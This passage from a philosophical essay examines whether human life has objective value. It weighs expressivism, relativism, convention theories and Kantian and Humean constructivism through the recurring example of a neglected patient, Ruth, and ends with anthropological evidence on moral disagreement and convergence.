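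Mark van Roojen identified a problem with Blackburn's account in 1996. We can replace the first line with "It is wrong to value Ruth's life and not be in favor of rescuing her." On Blackburn's account, this expresses the same disapproval as the original line, so the new argument should also be valid, but it isn't. Someone who accepts its premises and still isn't in favor of rescuing Ruth fails by her own standards but doesn't contradict herself, like a man who smokes though he thinks smoking is wrong. Blackburn needed to explain contradiction, but his account explains only this much more common kind of conflict.

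Gibbard's solution resembles the method Russell used to prove Hume's law. Suppose we keep the facts about Ruth fixed and consider every complete set of standards a person could accept. Some sets count Ruth's life as precious and require her rescue. Others count her life as precious but don't require her rescue. Others don't count her life as precious but require her rescue for another reason, such as a nurse's contract. The rest do neither. Someone who accepts "Ruth's life is precious" rules out every set that doesn't count it as precious. Someone who accepts "If Ruth's life is precious, she must be rescued" rules out the sets that count her life as precious but don't require her rescue. All the remaining sets require her rescue, so "Ruth must be rescued" follows.

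This gives the right results, but a realist could use the same method and say that to rule out a standard is to believe that it is incorrect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* points out. Gibbard still has to explain what ruling out a standard is if it isn't a belief. The word "not" shows why this is hard. These are three different claims about Otto:

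- Otto doesn't think that letting Ruth die is wrong.
- Otto thinks that letting Ruth die is not wrong.
- Otto thinks that not letting Ruth die is wrong.

Suppose Otto thinks that letting Ruth die is not wrong. If thinking that something is wrong is just disapproving of it, disapproval alone can't account for his view. He doesn't disapprove of letting her die, but that would also be true if he had never thought about it. Disapproving of keeping her alive would mean thinking it wrong to keep her alive, which is a different view. Expressivists usually say that Otto has another attitude, such as tolerance, that is inconsistent with disapproval. But that inconsistency is what they had to explain. Other constructions, such as "and" and the past tense, seem to need further attitudes of their own.

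Schroeder has worked out a possible repair. On this proposal, to think an act is wrong is to be in favor of blaming people for it. Otto is then in favor of *not* blaming people for letting Ruth die, and the two attitudes conflict just as two plans can. The difficulty comes with sentences that mix moral and ordinary claims, such as "Either Ruth's life is precious or the chart is wrong." To make "or" work the same way everywhere, Schroeder has to treat even the belief that grass is green as being in favor of something, roughly of proceeding as if grass is green. He also expected the theory to fail for words like "possibly", and he presented it partly to show how much expressivists would have to accept to defend their view.

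Some philosophers hoped for an easier solution. If calling a sentence true is just asserting it, expressivists can say that "Ruth's life is precious" is true, and then explain valid arguments in the usual way. Jamie Dreier replied with the invented word "hiyo". Suppose people get Bob's attention by saying "Hiyo, Bob!" and later start saying "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. The new sentence is grammatical and we know when to use it, but nobody knows what "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about" means.

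Blackburn is unworried. A football fan can sneer at Tottenham or say that "Tottenham sucks", and he can also say that if Tottenham sucks, Everton is even worse. We understand him without believing in a mysterious property of sucking. A critic could answer that "sucks" partly means "plays badly", which is an ordinary description. The example still suggests that people can reason with words used mainly to express attitudes, but it doesn't explain how.

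### Whether life would be precious if nobody thought so

According to Blackburn, even if Ben is only expressing an attitude, it doesn't follow that Ruth's life would stop being precious if everyone's attitudes changed. He thinks that "human life would be precious even if nobody thought so" is itself a moral commitment.

Suppose a pill would make Ben as indifferent to patients as Otto is. After taking it, he would no longer say that Ruth's life is precious. It doesn't follow that her life would stop being precious, and Ben, who hasn't taken the pill, can say that it wouldn't. He values her life because she is conscious and wants to live, and the pill would not change that. Sinclair (2008), in *Free Thinking for Expressivists*, explains that anyone who disagreed with Ben would be approving of a bad way of forming attitudes, in which we care about people just as long as we believe that we care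 about them. Ben disapproves of people who form attitudes this way, and Blackburn has called their view absurd and immodest.

Nick Zangwill objected that this can't be an ordinary moral commitment. A person can think lying is fine and still understand moral words, but someone who thinks an act becomes wrong whenever he believes it is wrong doesn't seem to understand the word "wrong". Sinclair replies with the example of Freddy, who calls things "blad" when he disapproves of them and thinks he is right to call them blad just because he does. When someone asks why kicking dogs is blad, Freddy can say only that he thinks it is, which gives nobody else a reason to disapprove. According to expressivists, the purpose of moral words is to help people coordinate their attitudes, and "blad" is useless for that. Sinclair concludes that expressivists can agree with Zangwill that Freddy's word is not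 a moral one.

Sun (2022), in *Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence*, raises a different problem. Most philosophers and many laypeople take the claim that values don't depend on us to be about what morality is, not a moral claim. If Blackburn is right that it is a moral claim, they have misunderstood their own words, and he needs to explain how so many competent speakers could do so. Sun imagines a catastrophe that changes all of a group's moral views. If these people still take their new views seriously, they will presumably still think that their opinions don't make things right or wrong, so this belief does not seem to be one of the moral views that changed. Blackburn could say that the catastrophe left in place the one moral commitment they need to make moral judgments at all. This reply is reasonable, but it makes that commitment very unlike the others.

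Even if Blackburn's reading succeeds, critics ask how he differs from a realist. He can say that Ruth's life is precious, that this is true, and that it would be true whatever anyone thought. If calling something a fact adds nothing to asserting it, he can call this a fact too. Philosophers call this difficulty creeping minimalism, because expressivists can also use each word that seemed to mark the difference.

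*Metasemantic expressivism and the question of realism part 2* summarizes Dreier's 2004 proposal that realists and expressivists differ in how they explain what it is to have a moral belief. Realists mention moral facts, while expressivists mention only attitudes that resemble desires. Ana would say that her belief is about Ruth's value. Blackburn would say that Ana notices Ruth's fear and her wish to live, and responds by caring. He thinks a separate moral fact would be a "fifth wheel" between what Ana notices and how she responds.

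This makes the Euthyphro test harder to apply than it first seemed. Ana and Blackburn can both say that we value people because they have value. Blackburn means that we should care about Ruth because of what she is like, not because people happen to care about her. Ana agrees, but she also thinks that Ruth's value makes caring about her the correct response. Realists will complain that Blackburn has answered a moral question when they asked a philosophical one, but he doubts that there is a further question to answer.

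The American philosopher David Lewis suggested that quasi-realism is a form of fictionalism. Schwarz disagrees. A fictionalist says "Ruth's life is precious" as though adding a disclaimer that the speaker doesn't believe it, whereas Blackburn adds no disclaimer. Ben can therefore comfort Ruth's daughter without feeling that he has deceived her. An error theorist who says the same words may find that harder.

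### The side of the road and the ban on killing

Ben also thinks that people have built rules around caring for one another, and it is tempting to say that the value of human life is just a convention. Lewis gave the standard account of what a convention is. A Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) example is that everyone in the United States drives on the right. *Defining convention* lists the conditions Lewis set in 1975, and we can ask whether the rule against killing meets them:

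| Condition | Driving on the right | Not killing people |
|---|---|---|
| People do it and expect others to do it | Yes | Yes, in peacetime |
| The fact that others do it gives each person a reason to do it | Yes. If everyone else drove on the left, you should too | Only in part. If others began killing, Ana would still have a reason not to kill Ruth |
| People want others to do it | Yes | Yes |
| The practice is optional, because people could have adopted another | Yes. They could all have driven on the left | Doubtful |
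| Everyone knows all this | Yes | Yes |

The requirement that another practice was available matters most. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view. On this account, conventions solve coordination problems, in which people need to do the same thing but have several ways of doing it. Some groups shake hands, some bow, and some kiss on the cheek, and each greeting works as long as everyone knows which one to use. But encouraging people to kill one another would not be another way to solve the problem that a ban on killing solves.

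The rule about which side of the road to drive on and the rule against killing also solve different kinds of problem. A driver who knows that everyone else is on the right gains nothing by driving on the left, but a man with peaceful neighbors might gain a great deal by killing one of them and taking his land. People need the driving rule to know which of two equally good sides others will use, and they need the rule against killing because they are sometimes tempted to kill.

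A defender of convention can point out that "do not kill anyone" has an alternative, since many societies have protected their own members and allowed the killing of outsiders. That rule may serve members as well as a universal one, but it doesn't serve outsiders. Whether the two rules are equally good therefore depends on whether outsiders matter, which the convention was supposed to settle.

Some rules about human life are more like the convention about which side of the road to drive on. If two equally sick patients need the last bed, a hospital might give it to whoever came first or draw lots. Either policy could be fair, but the staff need to know which one to use. It doesn't follow that the patients' importance is also a matter of policy.

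*David Lewis On Convention* (2020) rejects the part of Lewis's definition that requires a possible alternative. If that is right, the ban on killing could be a convention after all, but calling it one would no longer imply that we could just as well have had a different rule. Some things that depend on human beings, such as eating and sleeping, are not conventions. If caring for one another is as natural to us as eating, Ben could hold that human life gets its value from our caring and still deny that this value is conventional.

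### Harman's implicit agreements

Gilbert Harman doubted that anything outside us could be evidence for a moral principle, and thought that morality rests on agreement. In the abstract of "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), reproduced on PhilPeople, he writes that it arises "when a group of people reach an implicit agreement" about how to treat one another. People can reach such an agreement without promising anything. In David Hume's example, two men rowing a boat fall into the same rhythm because each expects the other to keep to it.

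Harman cited as evidence that most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them. He explained this as the result of bargaining between people with unequal power. Everyone gains from a rule against harming others, but the rich and strong gain much less from a rule that requires equal amounts of help, because they would do most of the helping. So people settled on a strict duty not to harm and a weaker duty to help. Lomasky (1980), in *Relativism and Rights*, replied that Harman had given no convincing reason to abandon an ethics that is the same for everyone. The difference between the duties could also have other explanations, such as that a person can avoid killing anyone but can't help everyone who needs it.

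If Harman's explanation is right, unconscious patients like Ruth and newborn babies, who have nothing to bargain with, would be protected only because stronger people love them or fear being in their position one day. That may be enough for most of them, but it isn't what Ana and Ben meant when they agreed that each person matters for their own sake.

Harman accepted that his view made moral truth relative, and in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing* he compares right and wrong to simultaneity in physics. Two events that are far enough apart are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference, such as that of someone on a moving train. In the same way, he says, an act is right or wrong only in relation to a moral framework. But a physicist can work out how things look from every frame without picking one, while Otto's colleagues have to decide whether to treat Ruth and can't do so in every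 framework at once.

Agreements don't have to lead to relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who owns a house because of her society's conventions. She may still simply own it, not just own it by her society's standards. Harman, in *What is Moral Relativism?*, separates several relativist claims that people often confuse. One is that different people can be subject to different basic moral demands, and another is that a moral judgment refers implicitly to some set of standards. *Harman, Gilbert (1938–)* reports that he accepted a version of each.

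Harman held that different people are subject to different moral demands, because a demand applies to a person only if he accepts it, or rejects it only out of ignorance. Adolf Hitler knew what he was doing to the Jews, and he didn't share any agreement that forbade it. Harman therefore thought it odd to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the genocide, since "ought" implies that he had a reason not to. We can still say that Hitler was evil, that what he did was a catastrophe and that others were right to stop him. Ana could say similar things about Otto, and the hospital could dismiss him, but if he never accepted a duty to Ruth, Harman would not say that he ought to have saved her.

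"Hitler ought not to have done it" sounds odd, but perhaps only because it is far too mild, since we say the same of a man who forgot his wife's birthday. A description of a terrible crime can be too mild and still be true. Harman's view also implies that a ruler who killed millions with a bad conscience violated a duty, while one who did so without scruples did not. Most people would expect the second ruler to be at least as guilty. Harman can reply that how bad a person is and what that person has reason to do are separate questions, and that nobody gains a reason by being wicked. Anyone who thinks that people have reasons only because of what they care about will find this reply hard to resist. But realists think that Hitler did have a reason not to kill his victims, because their lives were precious.

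Reformers within a single society raise a problem for Harman's view. If a society's agreement permits slavery, and a woman there says that enslaved people matter as much as their owners, her claim seems to be false relative to that agreement, and the slaveholders seem to be right. Harman could reply that many slaveholders believed false things about the people they enslaved, so they may have rejected her claim only out of ignorance. They may also have accepted principles that slavery violated, such as that nobody should suffer without deserving it. And the enslaved people never freely accepted the agreement, so it is doubtful that it was theirs.

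The reformer can also try to change the agreement by persuasion, protest or refusing to cooperate. Harman thought of morality as a continuing negotiation, so he could see this as an ordinary part of moral life. But she would probably not say she is proposing new terms. She thinks the terms should change because slavery is already wrong. On Harman's view, she can show the owners that they are ignorant or inconsistent. But an owner who knows all the facts, and whose other commitments fit with slavery, has no reason to listen to her unless she can change what he cares about or make keeping slaves worse for him than giving them up.

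## Constructivism: value that follows from valuing anything at all

On Harman's view, a slave owner who knows all the facts, and whose other commitments fit with owning people, need not be making any mistake. Constructivists ask whether such a person is mistaken by his own standards. Like Ben, they think there are no facts about value apart from beings who value things. But they agree with Ana that someone can be sincere and still wrong about what matters.

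If Otto wants to be at the stadium by three and the only train leaves at two, he ought to be at the station by two. He didn't choose this truth, since he might prefer to leave later, but it wouldn't hold if no one wanted to go anywhere. Constructivists think all truths about what we have reason to do similarly hold from the standpoint of someone who values things and reasons about what to do.

Constructivists disagree about whether valuing anything at all commits a person to valuing human beings. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, thinks it does. Sharon Street, whose view owes more to Hume, thinks it depends on what the person values to begin with.

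### Korsgaard's argument

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard starts from the fact that human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. If Otto asks himself whether wanting to see the match is a good enough reason to go, and then goes, he has answered yes. Her argument, applied to him, is roughly this:

1. In choosing to go, Otto treats seeing the match as worth doing.
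2. Nothing about the match makes it worth seeing apart from the fact that it matters to him.
3. So he treats the fact that something matters to him as enough to make it worth doing, and he couldn't do this unless he valued himself.
4. What he must value in himself is his ability to choose his ends for reasons, which Korsgaard calls his humanity.
5. Ruth has humanity too, so Otto must also value her.

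Gewirth's argument was about what Otto needs in order to achieve his purposes. Korsgaard's is about what makes those purposes worth achieving.

Ana would reject the second step, because she thinks some things are worth doing whether or not they matter to anyone. Korsgaard objects that if Ana tells Otto it is simply a fact that he ought to help Ruth, he can ask why he should act on that fact. Korsgaard thinks realists end such questions only by declaring that some things just are reasons. A realist could reply that her explanation has to stop somewhere too. She thinks it stops at the value of acting for reasons, which nobody can coherently question, because anyone who asks for a reason to value it is already looking for a reason to act on.

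Langton thinks that Korsgaard's reasoning could fail at almost every point. According to her, Otto could:

- think it rational to go to the match without thinking that seeing it is good;
- think that seeing it is good without thinking that his choice made it good;
- think that his choices make things good without thinking that Ruth's do;
- think that Ruth's choices make things good without thinking that Ruth herself has value;
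- think that Ruth has value when she doesn't.

Critics have most strongly challenged the claim that a person whose choices make things good must be valuable herself. Langton points out that war can produce good poets and chicken manure can produce good roses. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, no longer relies on the general principle that whatever gives other things value must have value. She now argues from what it means to value a person. A father who buys his daughter a toy just because she wants it shows that he values her. When Otto goes to the match just because he wants to, he treats himself the same way and so shows that he values himself.

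In *The Value of Humanity*, Stern (2011) supports Korsgaard with the opposite case, a man who thinks that he and his life are utterly worthless. It is hard to see why he would think that doing himself some good was a reason to eat a piece of cake. John Skorupski replies that some things might still be worth doing even if human beings were worthless. A man who despised himself could work to save a forest, for example. But Korsgaard has already denied that anything is worth doing apart from its mattering to someone, so this objection will persuade only people who reject her second step.

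A more serious worry is that Otto may value himself only in a weak sense. Baehr (2003), in *Korsgaard on the Foundations of Moral Obligation*, argues that the sense in which we must value our own humanity is too weak to explain moral obligation. Going to the match may show that Otto takes his own wishes seriously, but it doesn't show that he thinks he has a worth that other people must respect.

Korsgaard also has to explain why Otto must value his humanity and not just something more particular about himself. She says people get their reasons from their "practical identities", the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as "nurse" or "father". Otto has a reason to check Ruth's drip because he is a nurse. But he could stop being a nurse, and if he asks why he should care about being one, citing another role only raises the same question about that role. Korsgaard thinks the questions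 end only when he reaches his identity as a human being, who needs reasons in order to act at all.

Stern doubts that every role needs this kind of support. A loving son knows he might have turned out differently with a different upbringing. But if someone suggests that he stop visiting his sick mother and become a ruthless city trader, he may see no reason in this to question being a loving son. Stern thinks the argument works better, at least for people who already reject realism, if it says that roles are worth having because they give us reasons to live by. Anyone who thinks it important to have such reasons must then value himself as a rational agent. Stern notes that without some way of showing that rational agency is what matters, Satan could use Korsgaard's reasoning to conclude that his devilish nature was valuable.

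### From valuing oneself to valuing others

Even if Otto has to value his own humanity, he might not have to value Ruth's. In 1996, Korsgaard answered that reasons can't be private, borrowing from Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a language only one person could understand. Skorupski replied that an egoist's reasons aren't private in this sense. Ruth can understand why Otto wants to see the match and agree that he has a reason to go, without having any reason to help him get there.

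Korsgaard's newer answer compares humanity to citizenship. Otto could value his own intelligence while caring nothing about Ruth's. But if he has the right to vote because he is a citizen, he has to accept that Ruth has it too if she is a citizen. Korsgaard thinks humanity gives people a similar standing. When we choose something, we claim the authority to make it worth pursuing, and we expect other people not to interfere. If Otto claims that authority because he is human, he has to accept that Ruth has it too.

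This is a good answer if choosing is like voting. But citizens get their votes from a law that applies to all of them. Otto can say that by going to the match he is only running his own life, not claiming authority over Ruth. Similarly, in Bernard Williams's reply to Gewirth, each of the sailors fighting over a plank could hold on without claiming a right to it. Korsgaard needs the further premise that choosing something means making a law for everyone, and Otto may not accept it.

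If her argument works, it applies to more than people who can make choices. Korsgaard thinks that when we pursue food, comfort or freedom from pain, we treat what is good for us as good absolutely. Only rational beings can think about whether it is good absolutely, but other animals have many of the same interests. She concludes that animals are also ends in themselves, which means they matter for their own sake. Her argument would also cover newborn babies, whom Gewirth had trouble including. It is less clear whether it would cover a patient like Karen Ann Quinlan, because it is hard to say what could still be good for someone who will never be conscious again.

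Langton's last objection was that we might have to think people valuable when they are not. Korsgaard allows that, from the outside, we can say only that people find themselves valuable. But she thinks this is no more worrying than being unable to see the colors you see by opening your skull. Her advice to anyone who thinks values are unreal is to "go and make a choice, and you will change your mind". The expressivist Allan Gibbard agrees with her on this point. He thinks that for someone deciding how to act, asking whether humanity is valuable is just asking whether to value it. Ana will probably not be satisfied, because she thinks Ruth would matter even if every agent had to think otherwise.

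### What becomes of Maria von Herbert

In her early essays, Korsgaard leaned toward the view that people simply have value. She later decided that all value, including our own, comes from our acts of valuing. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, she writes that "valuing is prior to value" and that her argument shows only that we can't value anything without valuing ourselves.

Langton objects that if this is right, Maria von Herbert had no value by the time of her second letter to Kant, when she valued neither herself nor anything else. In that case she was right to think she didn't matter, and we should not be sad that she later killed herself. Similarly, most of us think it would have been good for Maria to be happy, even though she no longer wanted it. If happiness is good only because people choose it, it wouldn't have been good for her.

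Korsgaard seems to accept part of this. She describes people who kill themselves because they feel worthless and think that nothing has any value. She finds it hard to say that such a person has done wrong, "for he has violated no value in which he still believes". But she adds that the rest of us can't hear of such a case without feeling betrayed.

Her later view can look contradictory, because it seems to say that people have value in themselves only because something gives it to them. Langton thinks it is consistent, because value that people give themselves can be intrinsic without being objective. Langton compares it to self-deception, which is a relation between a deceiver and someone deceived but involves nothing outside the person, since they are one and the same. But Maria could lose this kind of value without anything around her changing.

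Langton thinks that protecting Maria requires a value that doesn't depend on any condition, including a person's own attitude to herself. She thinks Kant believed in such a value. He taught that God commands what is moral because it is moral, and that not even God is the author of moral laws. Langton infers that human beings aren't their authors either, though many interpreters, including Korsgaard, read Kant as a constructivist. Kant never answered Maria's second letter, but Langton suggests he would have said that she had a dignity that nobody, including herself, could take away.

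A constructivist could reply that Maria still valued herself without realizing it. She begged Kant for something to relieve her emptiness, so she treated her own relief as worth having. If Korsgaard is right about what our choices commit us to, Maria was committed to valuing herself as long as she chose anything. Langton mentions that Kant probably thought it impossible for people not to value themselves. She answers that Maria's value would still depend on a condition, even if people always happened to meet it.

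A constructivist could also say that Maria mattered from other people's standpoints. If Korsgaard's argument works, Ana has to value humanity in everyone, including people who can't value it in themselves. Ana would then have good reason to sit up with Maria and grieve for her. This seems to me the better reply to the charge that constructivists must be indifferent to Maria. But Maria's value would still come from someone's commitments, so it would fail the Euthyphro test.

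### Street and the coherent Caligula

Street doubts that valuing something commits a person to valuing anyone in particular. On her definition, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a consideration is a reason for someone if the judgment that it is a reason "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons.

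On this view, Otto may have a reason to look after Ruth even though he denies it, for example if he was furious when another nurse neglected his father and can't point to any difference between the cases that he himself thinks matters. A reformer in a slave society can also be right when everyone around her disagrees, because her reasons depend on her own values and not, as Harman thought, on an agreement. But if a slave owner's values fit together perfectly, he isn't mistaken about his reasons.

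The hardest case for Street is an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He knows all the relevant facts, and his values are perfectly coherent. Street accepts that this Caligula would have conclusive reasons to torture people for fun. Korsgaard thinks Caligula must be making a mistake, because in valuing his own aims he commits himself to valuing humanity, including his victims'.

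Street doesn't find her conclusion alarming. She thinks real people have similar reasons because they share a human nature, and hardly anyone is like this Caligula. His victims, and everyone who cares about them, would also have conclusive reasons to stop him. But they couldn't correctly say that he had overlooked a reason of his own.

She also compares moral commitments to love. A woman may know that she would never have loved her husband if she had missed a certain party, but this gives her no reason to love him less. Likewise, Ana's concern for Ruth need not weaken if she learns that she would have lacked it with a different nature. The philosopher Michael Bratman objects that this confuses how strongly love moves us with whether it has any authority over us. A gambler may feel a strong pull toward the casino without thinking he ought to go.

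Other philosophers who draw on Hume have tried to say more against Caligula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that James Lenman thinks people have to work out together how to live, so Caligula's failing is political rather than a flaw in his reasoning. Dale Dorsey thinks Caligula undermines the understanding of ourselves that we share as social beings. These are good reasons for the rest of us to oppose him, but he can accept both accounts and remain unmoved.

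In later work, Street has looked for something that could give even Caligula a reason to change. Everyone who is attached to things faces the prospect of losing them. Drawing on Buddhist thought, she suggests that we can deal with this by identifying with awareness itself rather than with any particular person. Someone who did this would no longer be vulnerable to loss and would have compassion for everyone. If this is the best solution to a problem every agent has, every agent has a reason to adopt it. But it may alienate people from their own lives. A mother who saw her child only from this impersonal standpoint might escape grief by giving up something she had good reason to keep.

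### Whether Street's view is stable

Street thinks everyone who values things is bound by only one requirement, roughly that their values and actions be coherent. Someone who wants to catch a train must be willing to go to the station. Kantians ask where this requirement gets its authority. If it binds Caligula simply because he values things, then Street accepts that at least one requirement binds everyone, whatever they want. Kantians add that he has no reason to take the means to his ends unless the ends are worth pursuing, and Korsgaard thinks he can't regard them as worth pursuing without valuing humanity. Street's view would then become the same as Korsgaard's.

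Kantians say that if the requirement has no authority, the result is skepticism. Caligula and Ana would have desires, and some of their actions would satisfy them, but neither would have a reason to do anything.

Street can reply that being coherent is part of valuing something. If a man says he wants to catch a train but, for no reason, knowingly sits in a café while it leaves, we doubt that he wanted to catch it. This requirement would apply to everyone who values things, but it doesn't determine what they should value, so it doesn't lead to Korsgaard's conclusion. Whether it also answers the charge of skepticism depends on what we expect of reasons. Someone who thinks a real reason must hold whatever a person cares about will say that Street has described only how desires fit together, and Street would answer that there is no other kind of reason.

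Guardo finds a different inconsistency in Street's view. Street has claimed that one conclusion, constructivism itself, does follow from every standpoint, because she thinks an argument from evolution gives even realists conclusive reasons to accept it. But she also thinks that our reasons for belief depend on our standards. Guardo imagines someone whose standards tell her not to draw a conclusion if it would make her severely depressed. Street's argument might fail by those standards, so this person might have no reason to give up realism. Guardo thinks Street should drop the claim and would lose little by doing so, because actual realists have more ordinary standards.

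### Why anyone should care about being an agent

Korsgaard has also defended her view by comparing agents to houses. A house is a shelter, so a builder who asks why a house should keep out the rain doesn't understand what he is building. Similarly, she thinks being an agent involves acting on principles that could be laws for everyone. People who act badly are still agents, but defective ones, just as a house with a leaking roof is a defective house.

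David Enoch asked in 2006 why anyone should care about being an agent. Otto could say that he is happy to be a "shmagent", someone who does much the same things as an agent but doesn't meet Korsgaard's standards. Even if a good agent would look after Ruth, Otto still needs a reason to be a good agent. Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, describes a similar objection from Paul Guyer. Guyer argues that to answer Otto, Korsgaard would have to say that being an agent or being rational is objectively valuable, which is the kind of claim she wanted to avoid.

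David Velleman and Luca Ferrero reply that nobody can opt out of agency. A builder can give up building houses, but when Otto asks whether he has a reason to be an agent, he is already weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Some philosophers conclude that his question isn't genuine, because nobody can ask it from outside agency.

Enoch answers that being unable to avoid an activity doesn't give anyone a reason to follow its rules. Suppose guards make a prisoner play chess all day. The aim of chess is to checkmate the other king, but it doesn't follow that the prisoner has any reason to try. The comparison is imperfect because the prisoner can think about chess without playing it, while Otto can't think about what to do without being an agent.

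Ferrero now thinks that the appeal to inescapability works best as a defense and doesn't establish much about morality. That seems right, because even if Otto can't avoid being an agent, agency may require only that he weigh reasons and take the means to his ends. The coherent Caligula does both. Korsgaard would still have to show that agency requires valuing other people, so her argument again depends on the step from valuing Otto's humanity to valuing Ruth's.

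### Agreement under fair conditions

Other constructivists begin with what people would agree to rather than what a single agent must value. John Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their sex, class, talents or religion. He applied this test to a society's main institutions, but it also works for a hospital. If Otto didn't know whether he would be the nurse or the patient, he would be unlikely to choose a rule that lets nurses abandon patients. T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Ruth could reasonably reject a principle that allowed Otto to let her die for the sake of a football match. Both procedures seem to presuppose that persons matter. Rawls assumes that people are free and equal, and that facts such as their race or sex shouldn't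 affect what they are owed. Scanlon counts Ruth's objection as heavily as the same objection from anyone else. An aristocrat who thinks servants matter less could put only his fellow aristocrats behind the veil. Scanlon himself thinks we have to start with some judgments about reasons that no procedure produces.

Onora O'Neill tries to assume less. She objects that Rawls builds an ideal of the person into his procedure, and asks instead which principles everyone could follow in a group of vulnerable agents who depend on one another. They couldn't all follow a principle of destroying or undermining the agency of some of them, so she rules out principles of injuring, coercing or deceiving people. Her argument doesn't require anyone to believe beforehand that each person is precious. But the aristocrat can accept it if he doesn't count his servants as members of the group.

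## What agreement and disagreement between people show

Many societies have not counted slaves, foreigners or newborn babies among the people who matter. Some anti-realists take such differences between societies as evidence that there are no objective moral facts. Realists often reply that people agree about a great deal, or that their views have moved closer together over the centuries. Both sides make claims about what people believe and why, so evidence about actual societies should help in assessing them.

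### The argument from disagreement and the argument from convergence

Mackie's other main argument against objective values, besides the one from queerness, goes roughly like this:

1. Moral codes differ between societies, between periods of history, and between groups within one society.
2. When scientists disagree, it is usually because their evidence is incomplete and they are making different guesses.
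3. Moral disagreement is rarely like that. People approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society. They didn't adopt monogamy because they had found out that it was right.
4. So differences in how people live explain moral disagreement better than the theory that people perceive objective values, most of them badly.
5. So we should doubt that there are objective values.

Mackie knew that disagreement alone proves nothing, since people once disagreed about the shape of the Earth. He also considered the reply that everyone shares a few basic principles and applies them in different circumstances. He answered that people mostly don't derive their moral views from principles. Some things just strike them as wrong, and those things differ from person to person.

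A list of unusual customs supports only the first premise. To support the third, Mackie needs examples of people who agree on the relevant facts, are not merely protecting their own interests, and still disagree about what matters.

The realist's argument from convergence starts from agreement:

1. People who began with very different moral views have come to agree on some points, such as that slavery is wrong.
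2. The best explanation is that they were finding out something true, as astronomers in many countries did when they came to agree that the Earth goes round the Sun.
3. So there are probably some objective moral truths.

The American philosopher Michael Huemer defended an argument of this kind in 2016. He pointed to a long movement in much of the world toward equal rights and away from slavery, torture and conquest. A realist can also appeal to societies that agreed despite having little contact.

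The argument from agreement needs evidence that people came to agree independently, or at least by reasoning. A hundred societies that learned a rule from the same missionaries give us little more evidence than one. The realist also has to rule out explanations of the agreement that would work just as well if the shared belief were false.

### What anthropologists have recorded

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for moral rules in written accounts of 60 societies, including the Maasai, the Iroquois and the Highland Scots. They predicted that every society would approve of seven kinds of behavior: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favors and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property. In 3,460 paragraphs, they found 962 judgments of such behavior as good or bad, and 961 were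 favorable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed a lack of fear.

The researchers found approval of respecting property in 54 of the 60 societies and of helping relatives in 47, but of fair division in only nine. A missing record doesn't mean that a society disapproved, because the researchers tended to find more of the seven rules in the societies that anthropologists had written most about.

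Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies, using a computer to search for words connected with each rule. They again found most of the rules in most societies and in every region, with small differences by region and by how people got their food. This supports the earlier result but isn't fully independent of it, because Curry worked on both studies and both used the same archive.

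Neither study directly tests whether people value human life, because refraining from killing is not one of the seven behaviors. The psychologist Paul Bloom raised a similar problem in a comment published with the 2019 study. He thinks that someone who punched a stranger in the face would have a lot to answer for anywhere in the world, and that a rule against such attacks may be more basic than approval of bravery or property. Curry and colleagues also counted avenging a relative's death as helping one's family and going to war as helping one's group, so some of the agreement they found may be agreement that people should kill in these cases.

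Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) point out in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* that every culture forbids at least some homicide. Cultures disagree, however, about which killings to forbid. The agreement is also weak evidence that human life has objective value. A society whose members could kill one another whenever they liked would probably not last long, so we would expect to find such a ban either way.

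Rules about particular kinds of killing differ much more. In an earlier survey that Curry and colleagues cite, 90 of the 168 societies with records considered revenge by groups of relatives legitimate, and 38 of these considered it a moral duty. In *Homicide* (1988), the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson searched accounts of 60 societies for infanticide. For 35 of them, anthropologists had described the circumstances in which people killed newborn babies, and in 21 of these 35, the circumstances included the baby being deformed or very ill.

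People may also care less about wrongs done elsewhere. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, asked people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies to judge various harmful acts. People tended to judge an act less harshly if it had happened far away or long ago, or if a local leader had approved of it. Someone can be less upset by a distant wrong and still think it wrong, so this doesn't show that people think outsiders don't matter.

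### Disagreement about facts, about who counts and about value

Villagers who kill a woman as a witch may believe that she has murdered their children by magic. Their neighbors who don't believe in witches can share all their values and still be horrified. The philosopher James Rachels gave a similar account of infanticide among the Inuit. Families moved constantly in search of food, a mother could carry and nurse only one small child at a time, and parents looked for someone to adopt a baby before they let it die. Rachels concluded that these parents cared about their children as much as other parents do but had terrible choices to make. Differences like these don't support Mackie's argument, because people who share the same values can act differently when their circumstances or beliefs differ.

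Disagreements about who counts are harder to classify. Slaveholders' false beliefs about the people they enslaved may explain some of their indifference. But a clan that avenges a death by killing the killer's innocent cousin may have no false beliefs about him. Its members may simply think his life matters less than their family's honor. The clan agrees with Ana and Ben that some people matter for their own sake, but not that everyone does. So even if every society protects its own members, it does not follow that people everywhere think all human life is precious.

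Disagreements purely about value are difficult to find. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought he had found one among the Hopi of Arizona, whose children caught birds and played with them so roughly that the birds often died. Brandt asked whether Hopi adults allowed this because they thought birds felt no pain, and found that they knew the birds suffered. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams replied that an outsider can rarely be sure of having found all the beliefs that matter.

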